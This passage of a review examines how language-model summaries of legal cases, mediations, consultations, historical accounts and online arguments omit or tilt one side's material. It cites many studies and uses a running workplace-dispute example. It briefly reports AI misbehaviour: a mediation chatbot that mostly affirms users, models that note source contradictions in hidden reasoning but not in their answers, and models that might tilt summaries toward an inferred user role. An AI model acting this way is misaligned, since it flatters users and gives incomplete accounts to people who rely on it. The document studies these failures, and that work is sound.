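Training small models to imitate a larger one worked better. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, August 2026), a follow-up, trained small Qwen3 models on a larger model's summaries of 1,000 other Canadian judgments. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the share of missing facts in the 8B model's summaries fell from 30.0% to 17.4%, and the share of wrong facts from 11.9% to 9.1%. In the smallest model, missing facts fell from 55.9% to 31.3%, but wrong facts rose slightly. Ten training judgments were enough for most of the gain.

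Training the 8B model on summaries of the same judgments written by human experts lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.53, while training it to imitate Qwen3-14B raised the score to 0.78. The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from another model in its own family, whose writing already resembles its own.

These models are small, and the strongest ones of late 2026 may omit much less. GPT-5-mini, the closest thing to a commercial benchmark in the follow-up, scored 0.74 without special training, so it still missed or misstated about a quarter of the important content.

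### Swiss judgments summarised for one side's lawyer

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, labelled content by side. They took 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law, and had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise each for four different readers. The source stayed the same and the reader changed, unlike in a role-swap test.

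The simplest prompt asked only for a summary of the judgment. A second told the model that it was a judge with a duty to be impartial. In criminal cases, a third told it that it was a prosecutor who must consider facts both for and against the accused, and a fourth that it was a defence lawyer. The defence lawyer prompt asked for arguments in the client's favour, supporting facts, and answers to likely counterarguments. In private law cases, the prompts for the plaintiff's and respondent's lawyers were similar to the defence lawyer prompt.

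To measure how far the summaries favoured one side, the researchers had a language model list the facts in each judgment and class each as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defendant in criminal cases or the plaintiff in private ones. A model then checked which facts each summary included. The favourability score is the share of favourable facts kept minus the share of unfavourable facts kept. The researchers did the same for the court's legal reasoning.

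This score is a *retention gap*, the difference between the shares of each side's material that a summary keeps. The summary of Dana's complaint kept five of six details for one side and one of four for the other, a gap of 58 percentage points. The Swiss gaps, shown in the table in percentage points, are much smaller. GPT-4o's grading is listed first and a DeepSeek model's second. A plus sign means the summary kept more of what helps the defendant or plaintiff.

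| Summary for | Criminal: facts | Criminal: reasoning | Private: facts | Private: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 | +3.2 / −4.0 | −11.0 / −9.4 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 | +2.1 / +1.3 | −6.7 / −6.7 |
| Defence or plaintiff's lawyer | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 | +2.2 / −1.9 | −3.5 / −4.9 |
| Prosecutor or respondent's lawyer | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 | +0.6 / −4.4 | −4.1 / −2.5 |
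| Nobody in particular (law blog, written by experts) | +1.2 / +4.1 | −3.7 / −6.2 | +0.1 / −4.6 | −1.4 / −3.1 |

Changing the reader from prosecutor to defence lawyer moved the gap by only one or two points for facts and about seven for reasoning. In private law, changing the reader from the respondent's lawyer to the plaintiff's moved it by about two points for facts and at most 2.4 for reasoning, though the two graders disagreed about the direction of the change for reasoning. Many of these gaps are no larger than the amount they vary across the study's model combinations, and for facts in private law the graders often disagree about the direction of the gap.

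Human readers saw a much stronger tilt than the score showed. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases and judged whether each favoured the defendant or the plaintiff. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. The sample was small, and the annotators agreed only moderately. A plausible explanation for the gap between their judgments and the score is that a defence summary may include a damaging fact in order to rebut it. The score counts that fact as kept and can't detect the reframing.

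The lawyers' summaries are weak evidence about Dana's manager, because their prompts asked for advocacy. Summaries with no stated role are closer to her situation. Their largest gap was in private law, where they kept about ten points less of the reasoning that helped the plaintiff than of the reasoning against the plaintiff. The expert-written blog had a gap of one to three points on the same cases. Plaintiffs lost 64% of these cases, so reasoning against the plaintiff often supported the winner. A gap like this would be expected if a model kept the reasons that fit the ruling and dropped the rest.

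It is only suggestive, because Cho and colleagues did not separate the cases that plaintiffs won from those they lost. If the gap reversed when the plaintiff won, the ruling would be the likely cause. The summaries with no stated role were also shorter than the blog's, so they may have had to leave out more. In criminal cases, the prosecution won 57% of the time, yet the same kind of summary kept slightly more of the *facts* that help the defendant. A simple preference for the winner's story would not produce that. The researchers suggest that a summary with no stated reader may tend to favour the party who is seeking relief or defending against charges.

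They also warn that a model could infer a user's role from earlier conversations and tilt its summaries without being asked. Dana and Lee could then upload the same chat and receive different accounts of it. The study did not test this.

### Three summaries and a majority

*DRAssist*, the system for insurance and domain-name disputes, summarizes each dispute under fixed headings: the facts both parties accept, the points they disagree on, each party's demands, each party's arguments, and the precedents and rules they cite. A fixed heading for each party's arguments makes it harder for a model to leave one side out altogether.

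In one of the insurance cases, a truck owner claimed for a theft on 23 December 2002, four days after taking out the policy. The insurer replied that the theft had happened on 18 December, the day before the policy began, and that the owner had shown its inspector a different vehicle. The insurer also admitted that its inspector had not examined the vehicle properly.

The summary keeps this admission but wrongly lists it among the insurer's arguments. GPT-4o-mini later rated the admission a strong argument for the insurer, but with an explanation that it could undermine the insurer's position.

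GPT-4o-mini merged the three models' summaries one heading at a time, with an instruction to stay consistent with the majority. The researchers wanted this step to remove occasional invented details and make up for omissions. They checked the result against sentences that another program had sorted by type. For the arguments, the word-overlap score was about 0.4 out of 1 in both sets of disputes. The score combines both parties' arguments, so it can't show whether the summaries covered one party's arguments less fully.

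Majority merging might make a slant worse. The following example is reasoning and not a finding of the *DRAssist* study. Suppose the three models had summarised the truck case like this:

| Detail | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer dates the theft to the day before the policy began | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The insurer alleges that the owner showed a different vehicle | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
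| The insurer admits that its inspector did not examine the vehicle properly | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

The merged version describes a fraud and omits the main reason to doubt that the inspection could prove one. Model C's summary included the admission, but the vote removed it from the merged version.

If each of three models independently keeps a prominent detail 90% of the time and an awkward one 30% of the time, the gap is 60 points. A strict majority vote widens the gap to about 76 points, because it keeps the prominent detail 97% of the time and the awkward one 22% of the time. Including every detail that at least one model kept would narrow the gap to 34 points, because the awkward detail would then survive 66% of the time.

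Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which would weaken both effects. GPT-4o-mini may also have followed its instruction loosely and kept details that appeared in only one summary but contradicted nothing in the others. A majority vote protects against invented facts, since two models are unlikely to make up the same one. But a system could get that protection by checking the source for each detail that only one model reported, and keeping the detail if it is there.

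### Letting the parties correct the summary

In disputes that never reach a judge, a summary may shape the outcome earlier. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system from June that prepares people for mediation. A chatbot built on GPT-4o talks privately with one party for eight to ten minutes. In a separate call, the model then writes a report of at most one page for the human mediator, covering the person's priorities, non-negotiable points, areas of flexibility and communication style.

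The researchers tested the conversations on students preparing for a made-up quarrel between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. In the first version, 36.6% of the chatbot's messages affirmed what the user said, compared with 18.9% of human mediators' messages. Students who talked to the chatbot came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human mediator came to rate them as less important. New instructions to challenge vague answers and question the user's assumptions cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8%.

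A chatbot that mostly agrees with the user gives them little reason to mention facts that hurt their side, and its report can't include facts the user never mentioned. This is a guess, because nobody evaluated the reports. Bergen and Kraus warn that a mediator may rely too much on a summary that misrepresents a party's interests, but the procedure they describe has no step for the party to read and correct the report. They plan to run the system for all parties at once, which would at least give the mediator each party's story.

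Letting the parties correct a summary is an attractive safeguard because the person most harmed by an omission can check for it. Lee would notice at once that the question before "you're finished" was missing. Dana would have no reason to point it out, so the safeguard works only if both of them see the summary.

The American Arbitration Association, a US organisation that runs private dispute resolution, opened its *AI Arbitrator* in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties and has since extended it to commercial cases. Both parties must agree to use it. The software first summarises their claims, exhibits and legal sources, and they confirm or edit the summaries. It then writes an account of the whole case, with each side's position and a timeline, and the parties can send comments on this account to the human arbitrator.

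After that, the parties see nothing until the final award. The software analyses the key issues and drafts a decision, and only the arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft. A detail that a party restored at the first stage could therefore be lost again at the second, unless the arbitrator noticed it was missing.

There is little evidence yet on how well this works. The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that finish 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. The association does not report how often parties change a summary or what they add.

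The service also excludes disputes like Dana's. It accepts only cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that this rules out cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility, and Sam's memory of Monday's meeting is that kind of evidence. Even so, the parties' edits could be useful to researchers, since many would record a detail that a summary had left out and which side wanted it restored.

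## Public consultations and rival histories

A public consultation can have thousands of contributors, and someone has to condense their comments into a few pages for the people who decide. The main story is the majority's view, and the details that cut against it are what a minority said. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI to let far more people take part in such discussions. One benefit they cite is that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. That is hard for people to believe if the summary left out their views.

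### Three thousand opinions

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and a second group of 4,500 people judged them. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected the judge's own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The summaries did not include the judges' opinions.

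The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model as an automatic judge. Given a question, one opinion and a summary, it predicts the ratings the opinion's author would give. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. That is only moderate agreement, so the judge is better suited to averages over many opinions than to deciding whether a summary covers a particular one.

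Eighteen models then summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. Their average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on the automatic judge's scale, where a difference of 0.1 equals 0.8 of a point on the five-point scale. The best model was only about half a point ahead of the worst on the five-point scale. Scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off.

### Who counts as a minority

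For each of the questions on tariffs and AI, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. They counted those who said yes as the minority. On average, every model's summaries represented this minority less well than the other participants. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs, about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and was around 0.02 for AI.

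People can misjudge how unusual their views are, so the researchers also used software to compare the meaning of the opinions and flag those least like their neighbours. With this method, the average gap was 0.03 for tariffs, 0.04 for AI and 0.036 across all ten questions. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was about 0.001, so group size does not explain the result.

The shortfall is small, at roughly 0.3 of a point, but it appeared in every model. It is much less clear whether this is a loss of dissent. On tariffs, the software flagged the most unusual tenth of opinions within each of three groups: supporters, opponents and the undecided. One flagged participant liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. A participant who self-identified as being in the minority was unsure and wanted more data. Neither was arguing against the majority, and few people were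 both flagged by the software and self-identified as a minority.

The study shows that models cover unusual and hesitant opinions less well, but not that they cover the losing side less well. The finding fits the early loss of hedges and weaker arguments in the relay chains. Some of the gap may be appropriate, because a proportionate summary gives a rare view little space, and the person who wrote that view will find the summary less representative.

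The order of the opinions made little difference. The paper lists order bias among its contributions, but its test of two models on up to 1,000 opinions found no consistent pattern. A likely reason is that when hundreds of people make the same point, a model that neglects part of the list will still encounter that point elsewhere.

With only a few sources, order matters more. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models small sets of conflicting texts. They measured how evenly each summary drew on the texts by leaving some out and checking how much less probable the summary became. Where the texts took opposing views, the first text accounted for 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, though each set averaged four or five texts. When the researchers shuffled the texts, whichever came first accounted for 47%, so its content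 can't explain the effect. All seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured early texts to some degree.

### Asking a model to keep the conflict

When each side of a historical dispute writes its own account, the accounts can cite different evidence and leave out details. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* compares how different language editions of Wikipedia describe contested events in Romanian history. The Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330, have 119 citations between them, and only two appear in more than one edition. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations support the Romanian account, while those in the Hungarian article are about evenly divided. Until 2024, the Russian article on the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940 barely mentioned deportations, so a model that summarised only that article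 could not have supplied the missing information.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* also tests whether a model can summarise two such accounts together. Both describe a night attack in 1462 by Vlad the Impaler's forces on the Ottoman sultan's, which one side may call a victory and the other a failed assassination. A model extracted claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles and paired those that conflicted. It then wrote summaries under four instructions, and a separate model scored them from 0 to 1.

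| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report that both sides could accept | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, say which source claims what, and do not resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Given the plain instruction, the model often chose one side's version, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. The instruction to write as a historian worked almost as well as the one that explicitly mentioned disagreement, so a small change in wording may be enough to make the model include both versions.

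These scores overstate how well the method works, though. The study defines a neutral summary as one that describes the conflict and attributes each claim without endorsing it, which is nearly what the model was told to do in the last instruction. The test also covers a single event, and the model received the conflicting claims already paired. In Dana's chat, finding the pairs is the hard part, because nothing in "you're finished" shows that the message before it changes its meaning.

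Other tests of similar instructions had much weaker results. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It did so in only 35.3% of cases. In one failure, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict.

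In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models on 100 contested subjects. Each model wrote a three-paragraph report from sources that disagreed, and the researchers measured the share of its claims that some sources supported and others contradicted. A lower share is meant to indicate a more careful report. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and note conflicts lowered the share only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

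Differences in scoring may explain part of the contrast with the Wikipedia experiment. Liu and colleagues note that their method may split "A reports X, B reports Y" into two claims and count each as one-sided, even when the report as a whole is balanced. The judge in the Wikipedia experiment gave this kind of sentence the highest score.

Yang and colleagues wrote a plain prompt and one asking for a neutral assistant that treats all sources as equally important, but they don't report how the two compare. Their balance measure also doesn't record whether a summary states that the sources disagree.

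A model may detect a disagreement without reporting it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted facts the models had shown they could recall, and only about a third of the answers mentioned the contradiction. Gemini and two open models noted it much more often in their reasoning, which users often don't see, than in their answers, while Claude noted it more often in its answers.

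A model may not detect some conflicts at all. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations whether its sources conflicted. It worked well when the sources took openly opposed positions, but did little better than chance on news articles that told the same story with different facts and emphasis. Many quarrels are more like the news articles. Dana and Lee, for example, could each describe the afternoon without saying anything the other would deny.

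Choosing the content before writing may work better than asking a model for balance. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for sets of ten news articles about the same event. A model lists the articles' key points, a statistical method selects points that differ from one another, and the model writes the summary from those. The share of test questions that could be answered from the summary rose from 48% to 59% with Claude 3 Sonnet and from 55% to 58% with GPT-4o. These are old models, but the idea suits disputes because repeating a point doesn't improve its chance of being selected. Sam's recollection would have a good chance because nobody else's message resembles it.

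### False balance

One objection to preserving every disagreement is that some don't deserve it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines *false balance* as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. Journalists often do this while trying to be fair, and interest groups can exploit it to spread doubt, as the tobacco industry did. The paper also cites research in which a false claim swayed its audience even when a fact-check appeared alongside it.

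In a workplace dispute, false balance helps anyone willing to deny the obvious. If a summary gives every denial equal weight, a person who did something wrong can benefit just by denying it.

The main reply, from *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, is that a disagreement can itself be a fact worth reporting. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a model can report both accurately by giving each figure with its source instead of averaging them. According to the paper, this isn't enough when one account is demonstrably false, so such systems also need fact-checking.

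A summary can therefore mention a disputed claim along with who made it and what supports it. Suppose that Lee denies taking Dana's name off the client call and blames the calendar software, but the calendar's log shows that Lee's account removed it. A model could summarise this in at least three ways:

- "Lee took Dana's name off a client call."
- "Dana and Lee disagree about how her name came off a client call."
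- "The calendar log shows that Lee's account took Dana's name off a client call. Lee blames the software but gives no evidence."

The first version is probably true, but it leaves out the denial, so the manager would not know to ask about it. The second is false balance, and it is worse for Dana than the first is for Lee because it omits the log. The third includes the denial without making it look stronger than it is. It takes 22 words instead of 8, so a short summary has room for this treatment only on the points that matter most. One of the prompts in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) similarly calls for both versions only when sources conflict on a materially significant fact.

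The third version also leaves the verdict to the manager, which is wise because models often get it wrong when they have to decide which source is right. Yang and colleagues included questions with one correct answer and some false evidence. The best model, GPT-5, answered 61.5% of them correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.6%. Newer models may do better, but a sentence about the log's contents is easier to check than one calling Lee's story implausible.

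A document's length and strong wording are poor guides to how much weight its claims deserve. A prompt in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tells the model not to accept a conclusion on either basis, and to weigh the best evidence on both sides equally. The second instruction is sound if it means applying the same standard to both sides, but a model could take it to mean that both should look equally strong.

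### Opinions and testimony

Support for a claim means something different in a consultation than in a quarrel. If 30 of 300 people oppose a tariff, the policymaker needs to know that number, and a summary that gives their view about a tenth of the space may be fair. In a quarrel over what happened at Monday's meeting, the number of people who repeat an account is weak evidence that it is true. Five colleagues who heard the story from Dana add almost nothing to her word, whereas Sam was in the room and can give a firsthand account.

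Enríquez and colleagues list *correlation neglect*, the habit of treating reports that share an origin as independent, among the obstacles to good public discussion. A model that summarised Dana's chat as if it were a consultation would make the same mistake. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* describes prompts that have a model work out how common each opinion is before summarising them. With larger models, this can improve coverage of minority views. For testimony, a list of who saw what would be more useful.

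Conflicting opinions can also coexist, while conflicting testimony often can't. One person may value cheap imports and another factory jobs without either being mistaken, but Lee either removed Dana's name or did not. Most disputes contain both kinds of disagreement. Whether "embarrassing" was a fair word for the slides, for example, is a matter of opinion. A summary that treated every disagreement as a difference of perspective would make the question about the calendar look unanswerable, even though the log nearly settles it.

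The minority gap Zhu and colleagues found is a poor estimate of how often a model would drop Sam's account. The causes they suggest, rarity and hesitant wording, also apply to a lone witness who isn't quite sure. But in a consultation, another participant may well have made the same point, which gives some protection against such losses. Only Sam reported that Dana interrupted too, so if the model leaves out Sam's account, the summary loses that detail.

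## Online arguments and content moderation

Messages in an internet forum argument answer one another, so their meaning depends on what came just before. This makes forum arguments more like Dana's chat than court judgments are, or consultations, where you can read the opinions in any order.

*How did we get here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *summary of conversation dynamics*, which describes the tone and tactics people use with each other and how both change during a conversation. An ordinary summary mostly covers what they said about the topic. The paper includes three summaries of one argument about capitalism, one written by people and two by GPT-3.5.

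| Human summary of dynamics | Machine summary of dynamics | Ordinary machine summary |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker 4 questions Speaker 2's opinion, and Speaker 2 answers sincerely | Speaker 4 challenges Speaker 2 to explain | Speaker 4 "seeks clarification" |
| Speaker 4 rudely dismisses the answer | Speaker 2 perceives the questions "as confrontational" | Missing |
| Speaker 2 replies with sarcasm, which aggravates Speaker 4 | Speaker 2 defends their views with examples | Missing |
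| Speaker 2 apologises, and Speaker 4 accepts gratefully | Missing | Missing |
| The discussion becomes calm and civil | The tone "remains argumentative, but civil" | Missing |

The ordinary summary doesn't mention the quarrel. The machine's summary of dynamics does, but it describes Speaker 4's rudeness as something Speaker 2 perceived, so a moderator might conclude that Speaker 2 was touchy. It also leaves out Speaker 2's sarcasm, so the changes don't all favour one person.

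### How people and models wrote the summaries

The arguments came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The dataset pairs each argument that ended in a toxic comment, which moderators removed, with one on the same topic that did not. Hua and colleagues cut the toxic comment and the three messages before it, as well as the last three messages of the calmer arguments, so the summaries cover only what came before a possible breakdown.

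People summarised 50 of these arguments. In early trials, one person read each argument and summarised it, but the summaries consistently left out important information, perhaps because readers take in tone without noticing it. The researchers then split the work between two people. One read the argument and wrote drafts. The other, who never saw the argument, questioned the first about details such as whether a comment was openly rude or merely blunt, then wrote the final summary. The arguments averaged 940 words and the summaries averaged 71. The work took about 140 hours.

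GPT-3.5 summarized the conversations using three prompts. One was a request for an ordinary 80-word summary. Another was a brief request for the "trajectory" of the conversation, including tone and tactics but not specific arguments. The longest adapted the instructions for the human writers and added sample phrases.

### Foreseeing a breakdown

Hua and colleagues tested whether the summaries were useful by using them to predict which arguments would turn toxic. Half of the arguments did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A GPT-3.5 classifier made predictions for 100 arguments, and 20 students made predictions for 20 of those arguments.

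| Material read | Classifier's accuracy | Students' accuracy | Students' confidence (1 to 5) | Students' time per argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full argument | 60.0% | 60% | 3.5 | 132 seconds |
| Ordinary machine summary | 58.3% | | | |
| Machine summary of dynamics, short prompt | 58.8% | | | |
| Machine summary of dynamics, long prompt | 67.3% | 59% | 3.6 | 45 seconds |
| Human summary of dynamics | | 62% | 4.0 | 31 seconds |

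The classifier did better with the summaries from the long prompt than with the other summaries or the full arguments. The students were about equally accurate whatever they read, but the summaries saved them a lot of time. The human summaries also made them more confident than the full arguments did. Greater confidence without noticeably greater accuracy would be worrying in a moderator, but a study of 20 students and 20 arguments is too small to be conclusive.

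This test can't show whether a summary is fair, because two summaries that blame opposite people could both lead someone to correctly predict a breakdown.

### Tone and order

Hua and colleagues also compared the contents of the human and machine summaries of those 20 arguments. Tone appeared in all the human summaries and 75% of the machine ones. Changes in tone appeared in 75% of the human summaries and 50% of the machine ones. Patterns of exchange, such as a long back-and-forth or a third person jumping in, appeared in 45% of the human summaries and 31% of the machine ones. Tactics such as rhetorical questions were about equally common in both. The model wrote more about the topic than the humans did, although the prompt told it not to.

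A summary that omits tone can mention a provocation without showing that it was one. "Dana commented on Lee's last presentation" is true, but it leaves out that the comment was mockery, so Lee's remark about Dana's slides seems unprovoked to the manager reading the summary.

The order of events matters just as much. Compare these two sentences:

- "Dana mocked Lee's last presentation, and Lee called her slides 'embarrassing'."
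- "Lee called Dana's slides 'embarrassing', and Dana mocked Lee's last presentation."

If two summaries report the same two criticisms in opposite orders, most readers will blame whoever comes first. "They criticised each other's presentations" leaves out the order, as does "tension on both sides". The order also matters for an apology. If it comes before the worst message, it looks insincere, and if it comes after, it may have ended the quarrel.

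A follow-up study measured order directly. Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics*, set out to compare how two conversations develop, whatever their topics. Their method has four steps:

1. A model summarises the dynamics of the first conversation and turns the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as a sarcastic reply followed by a concession.
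2. The model looks for each pattern in the full text of the second conversation and scores it from 0 to 1. A pattern loses points if it appears out of order or if other patterns separate it from the one before.
3. The scores are averaged.
4. The model repeats the process in the other direction, and the mean of the two averages is the similarity.

The second step uses the full text because, as Jung and colleagues note, a summary inevitably omits some patterns. They tested the method on sets of three conversations, two of which were known to develop alike. It picked the right pair 92% of the time when the topics were the same and 94% when they differed. When the method instead compared lists drawn from summaries of both conversations, accuracy fell to 86% and 80%. The full text evidently contained useful patterns that the summaries had lost. However, the test conversations were partly simulated,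 and the study did not examine whose behaviour the lost patterns described.

### How complete chat summaries are

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones leave out much less. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 everyday chats, interviews, screenplays, customer service conversations, medical consultations and meetings. The prompt was "Summarize the above conversation." Completeness is the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary contains, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. The table shows four of the models, including the most and least complete.

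| Model | Completeness, everyday chats | Completeness, meetings | Completeness, all six kinds | Faithfulness, all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 61.6% | 70.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 36.5% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 61.8% | 19.2% | 42.2% | 93.3% |

GPT-4o left out about 40% of the key facts and GPT-5 about 18%, though the two were almost equally faithful. Checking only for false statements would not reveal this difference, which was largest for meetings, where transcripts averaged eight speakers and more than 10,000 tokens. Models that reason before answering were generally more complete than similar models that don't, but no more faithful. All 28 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

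These scores probably overstate how well the models summarize disputes. Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts, and people reconsidered only those it had listed and then rejected. A summary is therefore not penalized for omitting a fact that Gemini did not list, and the question before "you're finished" could easily be such a fact. The method also checks facts one at a time, so a summary could include Dana's joke and Lee's insult in the wrong order and still count as complete. None of the six kinds of conversation is a dispute, and the study did not classify the missing facts by whom they would help.

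*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a model can lose some kinds of content much more often than others. The study looked at long sessions in which people worked with an AI coding agent. When such a session outgrows the model's memory, a summary replaces the earlier messages. The researchers identified 269 user instructions in 44 real sessions and checked which ones the next summary kept. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requests for features, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and a prohibition is needed only to continue it *correctly*. The agent can also rediscover a requested feature by reading its own files, but may find no trace of a prohibition there. The study did not test summaries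 of disputes, since the user and the agent were not giving rival accounts of anything. A similar habit could still hurt Lee if a model treated the complaint as the task and the qualifications as optional.

### What a moderator sees

Moderators often start with less context than a summary would give them. On Reddit, volunteers work through a queue of posts and comments that users or automatic filters have flagged. The older version of the queue shows the comment, its author, the number of reports and little else. In a newer version, moderators can open a panel with excerpts from the surrounding discussion.

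Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators. Over 84% at least sometimes left the moderation queue to look for context, even when they had the newer panel. They most commonly looked for the rest of the conversation, which helped them judge tone and see whether an argument was escalating. A good summary could save them time, but one that omitted tone would lack much of what they were looking for.

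Context doesn't always change a moderator's decision. One moderator in the survey reads the whole thread after finding a comment that breaks a rule, but removes the comment anyway. Reading the thread lets the moderator find other people breaking the same rule. If a summary leaves out a provocation, the omission may therefore matter less for whether a comment stays up than for what happens to the people involved, such as who gets warned or banned and whether anyone notices the person who started the argument.

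### Cutting a chat into pieces

Summarising or screening a very long chat often means dividing it first. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children, and cut them into blocks of 50 lines. They wanted blocks long enough to give the context needed to interpret each message, but short enough for a language model and a human reviewer to handle. This division was not part of Roblox's moderation.

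Kaushik and colleagues found that Roblox's filters caught isolated explicit words but often missed harm that built up over several messages. A request for someone's username, for example, looks harmless alone but less so after questions about age and an attempt to move the conversation to another app.

Two hours of recordings that the researchers transcribed by hand contained 10,731 messages, or about 90 a minute. At that rate, a 50-line block covers only roughly half a minute of play, with messages from many players mixed together. An insult could easily fall into a different block from the taunt that provoked it, and an apology five minutes later almost certainly would.

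Dana's 60 messages would fill one block of 50, and the last ten would go into the next. If Lee's apology were among those ten, a model summarising the first block could not mention it, however fair or capable the model was. Overlapping blocks would keep neighbouring messages together, but would still separate a provocation in the morning from a reply in the afternoon. The Roblox study did not compare block sizes, so it gives no estimate of how often blocks separate related messages.

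### Disagreement and appeals

Moderators often disagree even when they can see the whole conversation. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, all made before ChatGPT's release. About one in seven belonged to a case in which moderators, human or automated, had made conflicting decisions. Slightly over half of these disputed decisions came from cases with only human moderators. Disputes were especially common over trolling and other behaviour where the user's intent was unclear.

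The communities were mostly political or controversial, so the rate may be lower elsewhere on Reddit. But a case counts as undisputed if nobody took a second look, which would hide some disagreement. Either way, a summary can't be judged only by whether it leads a moderator to the right decision, because experienced people disagree about what that is in many of the hardest cases.

Automated decisions need particular care. When a bot acted first and a human last, the human reversed a removal in 93% of cases. Alipour and colleagues also found that current language models matched moderators' final decisions less well in disputed cases than in undisputed ones.

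Reddit is nevertheless giving language models a larger role. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), a tool called Rules Hub checks whether a post violates the intent of a community's rules. Moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. This and related tools will eventually replace the enforcement functions of Reddit's older rule-based filter, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

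Rules Hub classifies posts rather than summarising arguments for moderators. There is little public evidence that platforms give moderators AI summaries of reported arguments, and no published study appears to have tested whether such summaries change moderators' decisions. The closest evidence is the experiment by Hua and colleagues, but the students in it predicted toxic comments and did not decide what to remove or whom to ban. The researchers warn against using these summaries for automated moderation. They write that if the summaries become reliable enough to inform human decisions, users should know which mistakes to expect.

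The risk may be greatest in appeals. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, note that human moderators now mostly handle borderline cases and appeals, and argue that language models should only assist them. By the time a user appeals, the platform's main story is that they broke a rule. The appeal often depends on a detail that cuts against that story, such as a provocation, a joke between friends or a quotation taken for the user's own words. If the reviewer sees only a summary built around the violation, that detail may be missing again. It would be safer to show the reviewer the user's own explanation next to the original messages, including those sent before the reported one.

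## Personal conflicts told by one side

Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot usually gives it only their own account. A moderator who doubts a summary of a thread can read the thread, but here there is no other record to check. The main story is the user's, and a summary can include details that cut against it only if the user lets them slip, for example in a small admission.

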